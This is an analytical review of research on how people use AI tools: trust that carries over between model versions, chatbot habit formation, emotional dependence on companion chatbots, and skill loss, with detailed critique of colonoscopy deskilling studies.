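There is little evidence that such training works. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, some participants first saw two examples in which the AI expressed uncertainty, while others saw two in which it expressed confidence. This made no difference to how well calibrated their trust was. But two examples are very few, and the experiment did not test training with many errors and immediate answers.

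Training also works only for errors that somebody has already found. If neither the supplier nor the clinic knows about a fault, users would still have to discover it in ordinary work.

### When a new model replaces the old one

What a user has learned about one model's errors may be wrong for the next. Suppose the January version of the assistant makes four errors a week, all in patients with skin complaints. The doctor has learned this, so she checks every such patient and catches all four. The May version makes only three errors a week, all in patients who take several drugs. If she still checks only the patients with skin complaints, errors reaching patients rise from zero to three a week even though the assistant has improved, and she does worse than a newcomer who checks everything.

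Whether people behave like this depends on what they carry over from one system to the next. People can trust a system before they use it. Beltrão and colleagues analysed the answers of 938 people who rated their trust in facial recognition for policing or payments after watching a video of two to four minutes. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, people's general readiness to trust AI and their familiarity with similar systems were among the most consistent predictors of their trust in the new one. So users probably have some trust in a successor before they use it, particularly if it has the same name and appearance. But both findings are about how much people trust a system, and don't show whether people carry over beliefs about where it fails.

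The logistics experts' experience suggests that trust doesn't fully carry over either. Kahr and colleagues found that frequent efforts to improve the planning system disrupted the growth of trust and made the system harder to understand and control. This disruption could be useful if it made people check again, but it could also make them give up on learning the system's errors, since what they learned would soon be out of date. The interviews don't show which of these happened.

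Driver studies don't show what carries over from one version to the next either. The Volvo's software changed twice while IIHS was collecting data, but each of the three groups drove a different version, so no driver went through an update during their month with the car. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users as one model replaces another, choose the date of the switch at random, and ask users before and after it which cases they would check. They would also need to tell only some of the users about the switch, because people who don't know that a model has changed have no reason to look for new errors.

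## How long do habits and emotional dependence take to form?

A doctor may know exactly where her clinic's AI assistant makes mistakes and still open it for every patient, because opening it along with the notes has become a habit. She had to notice its mistakes to learn how far to trust it, but a habit can form through repetition alone.

### Habit, frequent use and dependence

Psychologists define a habit as a behaviour that a cue triggers automatically because the person has learned to associate the two (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, 2023). The cue may be a place, a time of day, a mood or the presence of other people. Sometimes only the start of the action is habitual. Someone may cycle to work without deciding to, but still steer consciously. Similarly, a person may open a chatbot without thinking whenever a difficult email arrives, then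 word the request carefully.

Frequent use is not enough to show a habit. If the clinic requires its doctors to consult the assistant 20 times a day, a doctor may do so without forming a habit, and stop as soon as the rule is lifted.

Emotional dependence means needing the system in order to feel all right, and suffering when it is unavailable. A person who asks a chatbot about the weather every morning has a habit but would hardly mind an outage. Another person might use a companion chatbot, a product designed for friendship or romance, only rarely, after family arguments, but still be dependent on it because they cannot calm down without it.

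### Formation times from 18 to 254 days

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to pick a healthy action and do it once a day for 84 days, always after the same event. One example was eating a piece of fruit with lunch. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the action felt, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's scores:

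*y* = *a* − *b*e^(−*cx*)

Here *y* is automaticity on day *x*, *a* is the plateau it reaches, *b* is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and *c* sets the speed. The remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, so early repetitions add more than later ones. The volunteers took a median of 66 days to reach 95% of their plateau, with a range of 18 to 254. Missing one day made little difference.

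If automaticity starts at zero, the time to reach 95% is about 3/*c*. On this basis, the table shows how much of the habit three people would have formed at different points.

| Days to reach 95% of plateau | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (fastest) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 66 (median) | 27% | 72% | 98% |
| 254 (slowest) | 8% | 28% | 63% |

A four-week study would therefore catch nearly all of the change in the fastest person and about a quarter of it in the slowest.

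The longest times are uncertain because Lally and colleagues stopped collecting data on day 84 and got the figure of 254 days by extending a curve beyond their observations. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, and eight of the others showed no increase in automaticity.

Later research has not narrowed the range. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 experiments on health habits and found only four that reported how long the habits took to form. Two of these gave medians of 59 and 66 days, and individuals took from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit. Daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become habitual when done in the morning and 154 days when done in the evening. Singh and colleagues judged 11 of the 20 experiments to be at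 high risk of bias.

These studies relied on people's own reports, whereas *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (Buyalskaya et al., 2023) used electronic records of gym visits and of handwashing in hospitals. For each person, the researchers looked for the circumstances that best predicted the behaviour, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They counted a habit as formed once the behaviour's predictability had roughly levelled off. According to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the records covered more than 30,000 gymgoers and 3,000 hospital workers. The gym habit took about six months on average to form, and handwashing took a few weeks. Some hospital workers may have had the habit before the recording started, so a few weeks may be too short an estimate for beginners.

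Complexity probably explains part of this difference. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviours and handwashing the second simplest, after sitting. Opening a chatbot is much more like handwashing than exercise, and it brings an answer within seconds. This suggests that people who use one in the same situation every day would form a habit in weeks rather than months. But that is only a guess based on other behaviours, and the volunteers in the health studies were trying to form a habit, which few chatbot users are.

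The evidence doesn't support a fixed time. In Lally and colleagues' study alone, the slowest person took 14 times as long as the fastest. If the clinic's supplier releases a new version every four months, most doctors who form habits at these speeds will form them before the next release, but some will not.

A new model version may not interrupt habit formation. People change habits more easily when their surroundings change, but a new model behind the same button leaves the cue for the habit unchanged. A doctor could start forming a habit with the January version and finish with the May version, so researchers could attribute the habit to the product but not easily to either model.

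### Continued use after two tasks

People may keep using AI after very little exposure, even when it doesn't help them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave American adults simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake in a sentence. In one experiment with 592 people, they told some to do two tasks with a chatbot and others to do two alone, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

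Participants who had just used the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Working alone did not reduce later use below the control group's level, so the difference seems to arise because using AI encouraged more AI use. Those who chose the chatbot took about seven seconds longer than those who did not.

This could be the start of a habit, but there are two simpler explanations. People may have carried on as they were because nothing prompted them to switch. Yu and colleagues accept that this inertia could explain the result, since they measured people's choices immediately after the first two tasks. People may also have overestimated how much time AI saves. In a separate experiment, they expected it to save them 56 seconds per task, when the actual difference was less than eight. Using the chatbot made this kind of error worse, as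 people who had just used it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

Two repetitions would take the median person only about 9% of the way to a full habit on Lally and colleagues' curve. A habit is still possible, because Lally's volunteers acted once a day, and neuroscientists have trained simple motor habits in times ranging from less than an hour to several hours. But participants in the chatbot study made all their choices in one sitting, with the chatbot on the same page as the task, which makes inertia or a mistaken belief more likely.

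Researchers could separate the explanations by bringing people back a week later. Inertia should have gone by then, while a belief or a habit could remain. They could then show half the participants how long the tasks take with and without AI. If the extra use came from a mistaken belief, it should fall in that half, whereas a habit should be harder to change. Similarly, Buyalskaya and her co-authors found that gym-goers with more predictable routines responded less to a programme designed to increase their visits.

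Even if the effect is only inertia, it could lead to a habit. Each time people carry on using the chatbot, they repeat the action in the same setting, which is how habits form.

### Companion chatbots over three and four weeks

To study emotional dependence, researchers have mostly measured people's social lives and feelings before and after a few weeks of chatbot use. They have not tracked how dependence grows day by day, the way Lally and colleagues tracked habits.

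In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text chatbot or one of two voice chatbots, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in.

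The lack of an effect has three possible explanations. The type of chatbot and conversation may not matter. Four weeks may be too short, especially if dependence grows as slowly as some habits do. Or the conditions may have been too alike, since everyone had a chatbot and only had to use it for five minutes a day, a total of two hours and twenty minutes over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one makes people more or less lonely.

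A longer and more varied trial could distinguish between these explanations. If the original groups differed after six months, four weeks was too short. If adding a group with no chatbot and a group that used one for an hour a day revealed a difference within four weeks, the original conditions were too similar. If all the groups remained similar for a year, and the margins of error were narrow enough to rule out any worrying effect, the best explanation would be that there is no effect.

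In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

This makes it less likely that the MIT and OpenAI researchers found no effect only because everyone had a chatbot. It doesn't settle the matter, because the trial was fairly small and required three and a half hours of use in total. By a standard calculation, a simple comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Three weeks may also be too short, although Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier work suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot forms after about a week of regular contact.

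An average could also hide opposite effects if the chatbot made some people lonelier and others less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and that those who did reported larger effects on their social lives. However, the measure of impact counted help and harm alike, so the result doesn't show who was worse off.

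### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

People in the four-week trial were randomly assigned a chatbot, but they chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. So heavy use may have made people lonelier, for example by replacing time with friends, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. A third factor, such as an illness that kept someone at home, could also have increased both.

Other comparisons between users have the same weakness, and their results differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest.

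Following the same people over time can show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. They ran four surveys, each covering the previous four months, and 26% to 30% of respondents to each survey had used chatbots socially, for example for company or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

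People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use also predicted greater isolation four months after that. So loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

The second half of that loop is less certain. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that people's sense of connection is part of a stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to change. If so, the same harm could appear within months on one measure and much later on another. The isolation result could also be a fluke, and Folk and Dunn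 advise caution because their analysis was exploratory.

The order of events doesn't rule out other causes either. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events and found that a breakup tended to come before a loss of connection but not before an increase in chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the pattern, but something they didn't ask about could. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and all of them had to remember how often they had used chatbots over four months, which people don't do very accurately. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies in which the correlation between reported and recorded use of digital media was only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match.

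Another approach is to compare each user with a similar person who doesn't use a companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) makes such a comparison, based on how people's language changed after they began using companions. Users expressed more loneliness and suicidal thoughts than the comparison group, but also showed more interest in other people. Matching can only account for differences that the researchers could measure. If people started using a companion because of a crisis that had not yet shown up in their writing, the researchers would mistake the effects of the crisis for effects of the companion.

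Random assignment avoids this problem, but most randomized trials so far have been short. Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, exchange messages with another student, or keep a journal. The trial lasted two weeks, according to Metko. Loneliness fell most among students who messaged another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. The results don't suggest that two weeks with a chatbot made students lonelier than keeping a journal did, but the trial was too short to show what would happen over a year.

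Dunn's earlier experiments found that people often feel better immediately after a conversation, so a test at that point could be even more misleading. If the 12-month result is right, the same activity can comfort people on the day and leave them more isolated months later. The surveys were four months apart, so they can't show whether isolation rose in, say, the first week or the fifteenth.

To find out, researchers could survey people every week and randomly vary how much they use a chatbot. Assigning lonely people to hours of daily use would be hard to justify, but researchers could recruit people who already use a companion heavily and help a random half cut down. If heavy use had been making them lonelier, that half should become less lonely than the others, unless the damage outlasts the heavy use. If loneliness had been driving the use, cutting down would not help, and might make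 them feel worse. The weekly surveys would also show how long any recovery took.

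## How quickly do people lose skills to AI?

A doctor who opens an AI assistant out of habit gets less practice at working without it. If the assistant goes offline, she may do worse for any of three reasons. She may make less effort because she is used to having help. She may never have learned the skill because she had the assistant throughout her training. Or she may have lost the skill through lack of practice.

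People call all three deskilling, though *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper about medical training, uses the word only for the decay of a skill someone already had. All three make the skilling effect negative, because that effect compares only how well people work unaided, but they develop at different speeds. Effort can drop within minutes, a failure to learn takes as long as the learning would have taken, and an established skill may take months or years to decay. In principle, someone whose skill has decayed can simply go back to practising, while someone who never learned needs teaching and someone who has stopped trying may only need a reason to try.

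Researchers can use fairly simple tests to tell whether a person is holding back effort, never learned a skill, or has lost it. If a bonus for correct answers restores her performance, she was holding back effort. If she passed the same test before she had the tool, she had learned the skill, and if she now fails it even when she tries hard, the skill has decayed.

### Reduced effort within minutes

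*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on 1,222 people, in sessions of about 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, 354 American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a chatbot that already had each solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

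Much of that 17-point gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They wanted to leave out people who could not do fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the chatbot group. Suppose that 24% of the people left in the chatbot group could not have passed alone, and that they solved 20% of the final problems. If everyone else in the group matched the control group's 74%, the chatbot group would average 61%, and 13 of the 17 points would come from the exclusions rather than from using AI.

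Liu and colleagues corrected this problem in a second experiment with 667 people. They gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluded people based on those results, which removed about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The chatbot group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. They found a similar loss in reading comprehension in the third experiment.

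Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so decay can't explain the six-point gap. The chatbot group may have tried less hard, or they may have missed the practice the control group got from working through 11 problems and seeing the solution after each mistake. Out of every hundred problems, the chatbot group skipped three more than the control group and got three more wrong. Even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only half the gap. The other half could come from careless work or a lack of practice.

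In the second experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for answers may have caused the lower score, but the people who did so may also have been less able or less motivated from the start. People who said they had not used the chatbot at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, who had also worked without help. Not using a chatbot can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, in ways that three easy problems did not reveal.

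Participants also received the same payment however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to persist than a doctor treating a patient. The researchers tested people only straight after removing the chatbot, so the loss may have lasted no longer than the session.

A company could run a test like this in an afternoon, before releasing a model. Harms this fast take so little time to observe that the interval between releases hardly matters. However, an effect measured in minutes may not predict a lasting one.

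### Failing to learn something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior software developers who didn't know Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

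The developers who used the assistant missed a chance to learn Trio, but they didn't lose a skill, because none of them had known Trio before. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

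Some people learned well with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the assisted developers into six patterns of use, with two to seven people in each. Those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. But the developers chose their own pattern, so more capable or more curious people may simply have asked better questions.

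A larger experiment did vary how students used AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that the experiment ran in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

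Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse marks once they had to work alone. Pupils with the hint-giving version got 127% better practice marks than those without AI, and the later harm largely disappeared. Both versions used the same underlying model, and the pupils had the same amount of time. The harm therefore depended heavily on how the developers had set up the product, and a supplier that noticed the harm could remove most of it without waiting for a better model.

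AI helps people learn in some conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some students an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. Studying without the assistant raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to it added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

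*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with the harmful ones and points to a similar pattern in how people used the tool. Among Contractor and Reyes's 211 participants, the gains were concentrated in those who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. These students also chose how to use the assistant, so only Bastani and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots shows that the type of help makes a difference.

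In all these studies, researchers could detect a failure to learn as soon as the lesson or course ended, but the consequences may come much later. A medical student who never learns to recognise a rare condition does no harm until she is a doctor and sees a patient with it while her AI assistant is offline, possibly ten years later. An exam without AI at the end of her training would reveal the gap long before then.

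### Decay over years

Some studies of established skills cover much longer periods. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm that had relied on software for more than a decade to do its fixed-asset accounting, such as working out how much value equipment loses each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they could no longer do this work properly themselves.

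This case shows that a whole group of professionals can lose a skill without noticing. We can learn little from it about speed, because nobody had tested the accountants along the way. They could have lost most of the skill in two years or gradually over ten. Staff also change over a decade, and anyone hired after the software arrived may never have had the skill.

Pilots have used automation for even longer, and it has affected some of their skills more than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study of airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which found that their manual control of the aircraft was largely intact. Their thinking skills had declined more, and they had trouble keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A test of manual control alone would have shown little harm from automation.

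Workers sometimes report a loss much sooner. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a 2026 study of a workplace AI deployment, professionals said after about six months that their manual planning and checking skills were fading. One, a physicist, said, "I always check the AI, and sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree." These are people's impressions, and the study did not test what they could still do. People can also doubt their judgment without having lost it, though a doctor who accepts an AI's wrong proposal does the same damage either way.

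*The enrichment paradox* (2026) estimates how quickly skills decay by fitting a forgetting rate to published findings in four fields. The fastest rate is about 25 times the slowest. The paper estimates that people who rely on satellite navigation lose about 1% of their spatial memory each month, and that pilots on autopilot lose about 0.2% of their situational awareness each month. At those rates, navigation users would lose a tenth of the skill in under 11 months, while pilots would take more than four years.

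The calculation treats every difference as forgetting, but the underlying studies don't establish that. The pilots' rate comes from the share who failed a test after long use of autopilot, and some of them might have failed it anyway. The navigation rate comes from a correlation. The third rate comes from Bastani and colleagues' pupils, who were learning new mathematics rather than forgetting what they already knew. Part of the 25-fold range therefore reflects different processes rather than different speeds of forgetting. The fourth rate comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have tested experienced professionals before and after they began using AI.

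### A fall within three months in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI software can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

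*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021, which was then active on some days and not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

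When the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with the software and days without it would therefore show a gain of about three points from AI, even though doctors did worse on both than they had before. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, told The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

But we would also expect a fall on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. They also had no centre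 that carried on without AI, so they couldn't subtract any change due to the season or the suspension. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from single before-and-after studies as a signal rather than a demonstration.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports the objection that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, but this is less damaging than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is almost the same proportion as the fall in the main measure, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The number of advanced adenomas found did stay the same, but these are often large, and a less attentive doctor would be more likely to miss small ones.

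Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, also does not fully explain the result. The two centres with the highest rates in the autumn had the largest falls, which fits that explanation. But nobody chose the four centres because they had just had a good autumn, so regression to the mean gives no particular reason to expect their overall average to drop.

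If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the best-known evidence of deskilling would reflect reduced effort, like the skipped fractions, rather than decay of the skill. The doctors might then recover quickly if the software were permanently removed, or if someone reminded them to look harder.

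van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal about the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably marks polyps, they argue, doctors may put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. If doctors had redirected their effort usefully, though, we might expect them to find more adenomas with AI than they used to find without it. They found fewer, unless the change in patients hid an improvement.

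Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. They also compared their result with aviation, citing a 2016 study in which heavy automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues' finding that these skills were largely intact weakens that comparison.

### No decline over three years in Japan

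*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and found no decline in unaided detection over the three years. Detection rates improved among doctors whose rate had been at least 25% before the centre introduced AI, and stayed about the same among the others.

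They tracked performance with a running total, a method known as cumulative summation. If the target is to find an adenoma in 25% of examinations, for example, a doctor might gain 0.75 for each examination in which she finds one and lose 0.25 for each in which she doesn't. Her total rises while she is above the target and falls while she is below it. This shows when performance changes, which a single before-and-after comparison can't.

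The study doesn't show what would have happened without AI. If experience had added five points to a doctor's unaided rate over three years and reliance on AI had taken five away, her rate would look stable. Every doctor was using AI in some rooms, so the study had no unexposed doctors for comparison.

An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the study as reassuring but noted that it covered a single centre, left out beginners and included developers of the AI system among its researchers. It also said that detection in the Polish study fell especially among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study had at least eight years' experience.

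In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out another pattern in the Japanese data. Doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers when working without AI. Henry and East suggested that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small and that the lesions were too big for the software to make much difference. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching had missed.

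The figures in the reply support them on one point. The team reported high-grade adenoma rates of 4.6% without AI (79 cases) and 3.0% with it (72 cases). But each group had 2,356 patients, so the rates per patient were 3.4% and 3.1%, which is hardly a difference. The published percentages are probably shares of something else, such as the number of growths found, which AI increases by detecting more small ones. The gap in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss.

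If Henry and East are right, they have found distraction rather than deskilling. A doctor distracted by the software would miss cancers while it was switched on, perhaps from her first day, so researchers would not have to wait for her skills to change. Their letter does weaken the case for judging doctors by the adenoma detection rate, since a doctor could raise her rate by finding many tiny growths and still miss cancers.

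### No decline after removing the tool in Norway

In the Polish and Japanese studies, doctors kept using AI during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) withdrew AI after doctors had used it. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did a series of examinations without AI, then a series with it, then another without it, for a total of 5,013 examinations. Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.

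Instead of adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm, the researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The results were:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before they first used it.

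A fall like the Polish one would have taken the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 22%. That is only just outside the margin of error, which extends down to about 23%. The trial was also less sensitive than its planners intended. They calculated that 688 examinations per phase would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, but by the usual formula for comparing two groups, they needed nearly 1,400. By that formula, the trial had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a five-point fall among the experienced doctors. The chance was below 50% for the less experienced doctors, partly because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

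The experienced doctors may also have used the AI too little to lose any skill. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively. The less experienced doctors did respond to the AI, but they were still learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

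Another study suggests that trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to inspect the bowel for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during training.

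The study included 6,000 patients but compared only two groups of three doctors, so its evidence is weaker than the number of patients suggests. If doctors' detection rates typically differ from the average by about five percentage points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three would often differ by four points or more. Chance could therefore explain the result.

### Why the studies may disagree

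A recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent, but the three main studies tested doctors in different situations and measured different things.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
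| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| AI use during unaided testing | On other days | In other rooms | None |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma, tracked over time | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | 29.7% before AI, 30.0% after |
| Main rival explanation | Different patients after January | Experience hid a loss | Experienced doctors hardly used the help |

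Pedersen and colleagues propose that deskilling may be temporary. Doctors might look less carefully while they expect the software to be back tomorrow, then recover once it is gone for good. This would reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results, and it fits the idea that the Polish doctors lost effort rather than skill. Pedersen and colleagues averaged over the whole last phase, so a loss that disappeared after a doctor's first few unaided examinations would barely affect their figures. They could check for such a loss by comparing each doctor's first 20 examinations without the software to her last 20.

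The choice of measure may also matter. If inattentive doctors mainly miss very small adenomas, the loss would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. Neither explanation accounts for the Japanese study, because its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did, and it counted adenomas of any size.

The simplest explanation is that the Polish fall came mostly from a change in patients. Two later studies, one with more than twice as many unaided examinations, found no similar fall. But neither had a comparison group that never used AI, and each could have missed a moderate loss. The colonoscopy studies therefore provide some evidence that AI can reduce unaided performance within about three months, and stronger evidence that a large, lasting loss is not inevitable.

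### How long the studies took

The first Polish centre introduced AI on 25 November 2021, and the last examination in the study took place on 9 March 2022. Two researchers collected the data from medical records between April and October 2022. The paper appeared online on 12 August 2025, nearly 45 months after the first doctors began using AI. Exposing the doctors to AI and observing their work took only three and a half of those months, or 8%.

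Peer review can't explain all of the rest, because Budzyń and colleagues were still searching for related research in November 2024, two years after they finished collecting data.

| Study | Period of examinations | From last examination to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, from first AI use | 3.5 months | 41 months | 45 months |
| Japan | 36 months | 19 months | 55 months |
| Norway, including the phase before AI | 43 months | 12 months | 55 months |

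If the fall in Poland was real and AI caused it, the harm took at most three and a half months to appear, slightly less than the four months between releases in the clinic example. A supplier on that schedule could in principle have learned of the harm before its next release, but it would have released 11 new versions by the time the paper came out.

Data collection in the Norwegian trial took 43 months, from November 2021 to June 2025, and the paper appeared in June 2026. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each of the three phases, all of which had to come from the clinic's ordinary patients. The experienced doctors did their last-phase examinations on average only a year after their first examination in the trial, so most of the 43 months were not spent waiting for doctors to change.

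The Japanese team finished observing doctors in December 2023 but didn't submit their paper until April 2025, more than a year later. The journal posted the accepted version that July. Bastani and colleagues made a draft public in July 2024, less than a year after their classroom sessions, and the journal version followed in 2025.

Quicker publication would help much less with a skill that decays as slowly as *The enrichment paradox* estimates for pilots. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients at first, then lose a tenth of that ability over four years and find them in 27%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point fall, researchers would need about 3,500 unaided examinations at the start and another 3,500 at the end. They would still have to wait four years, however many doctors they recruited.

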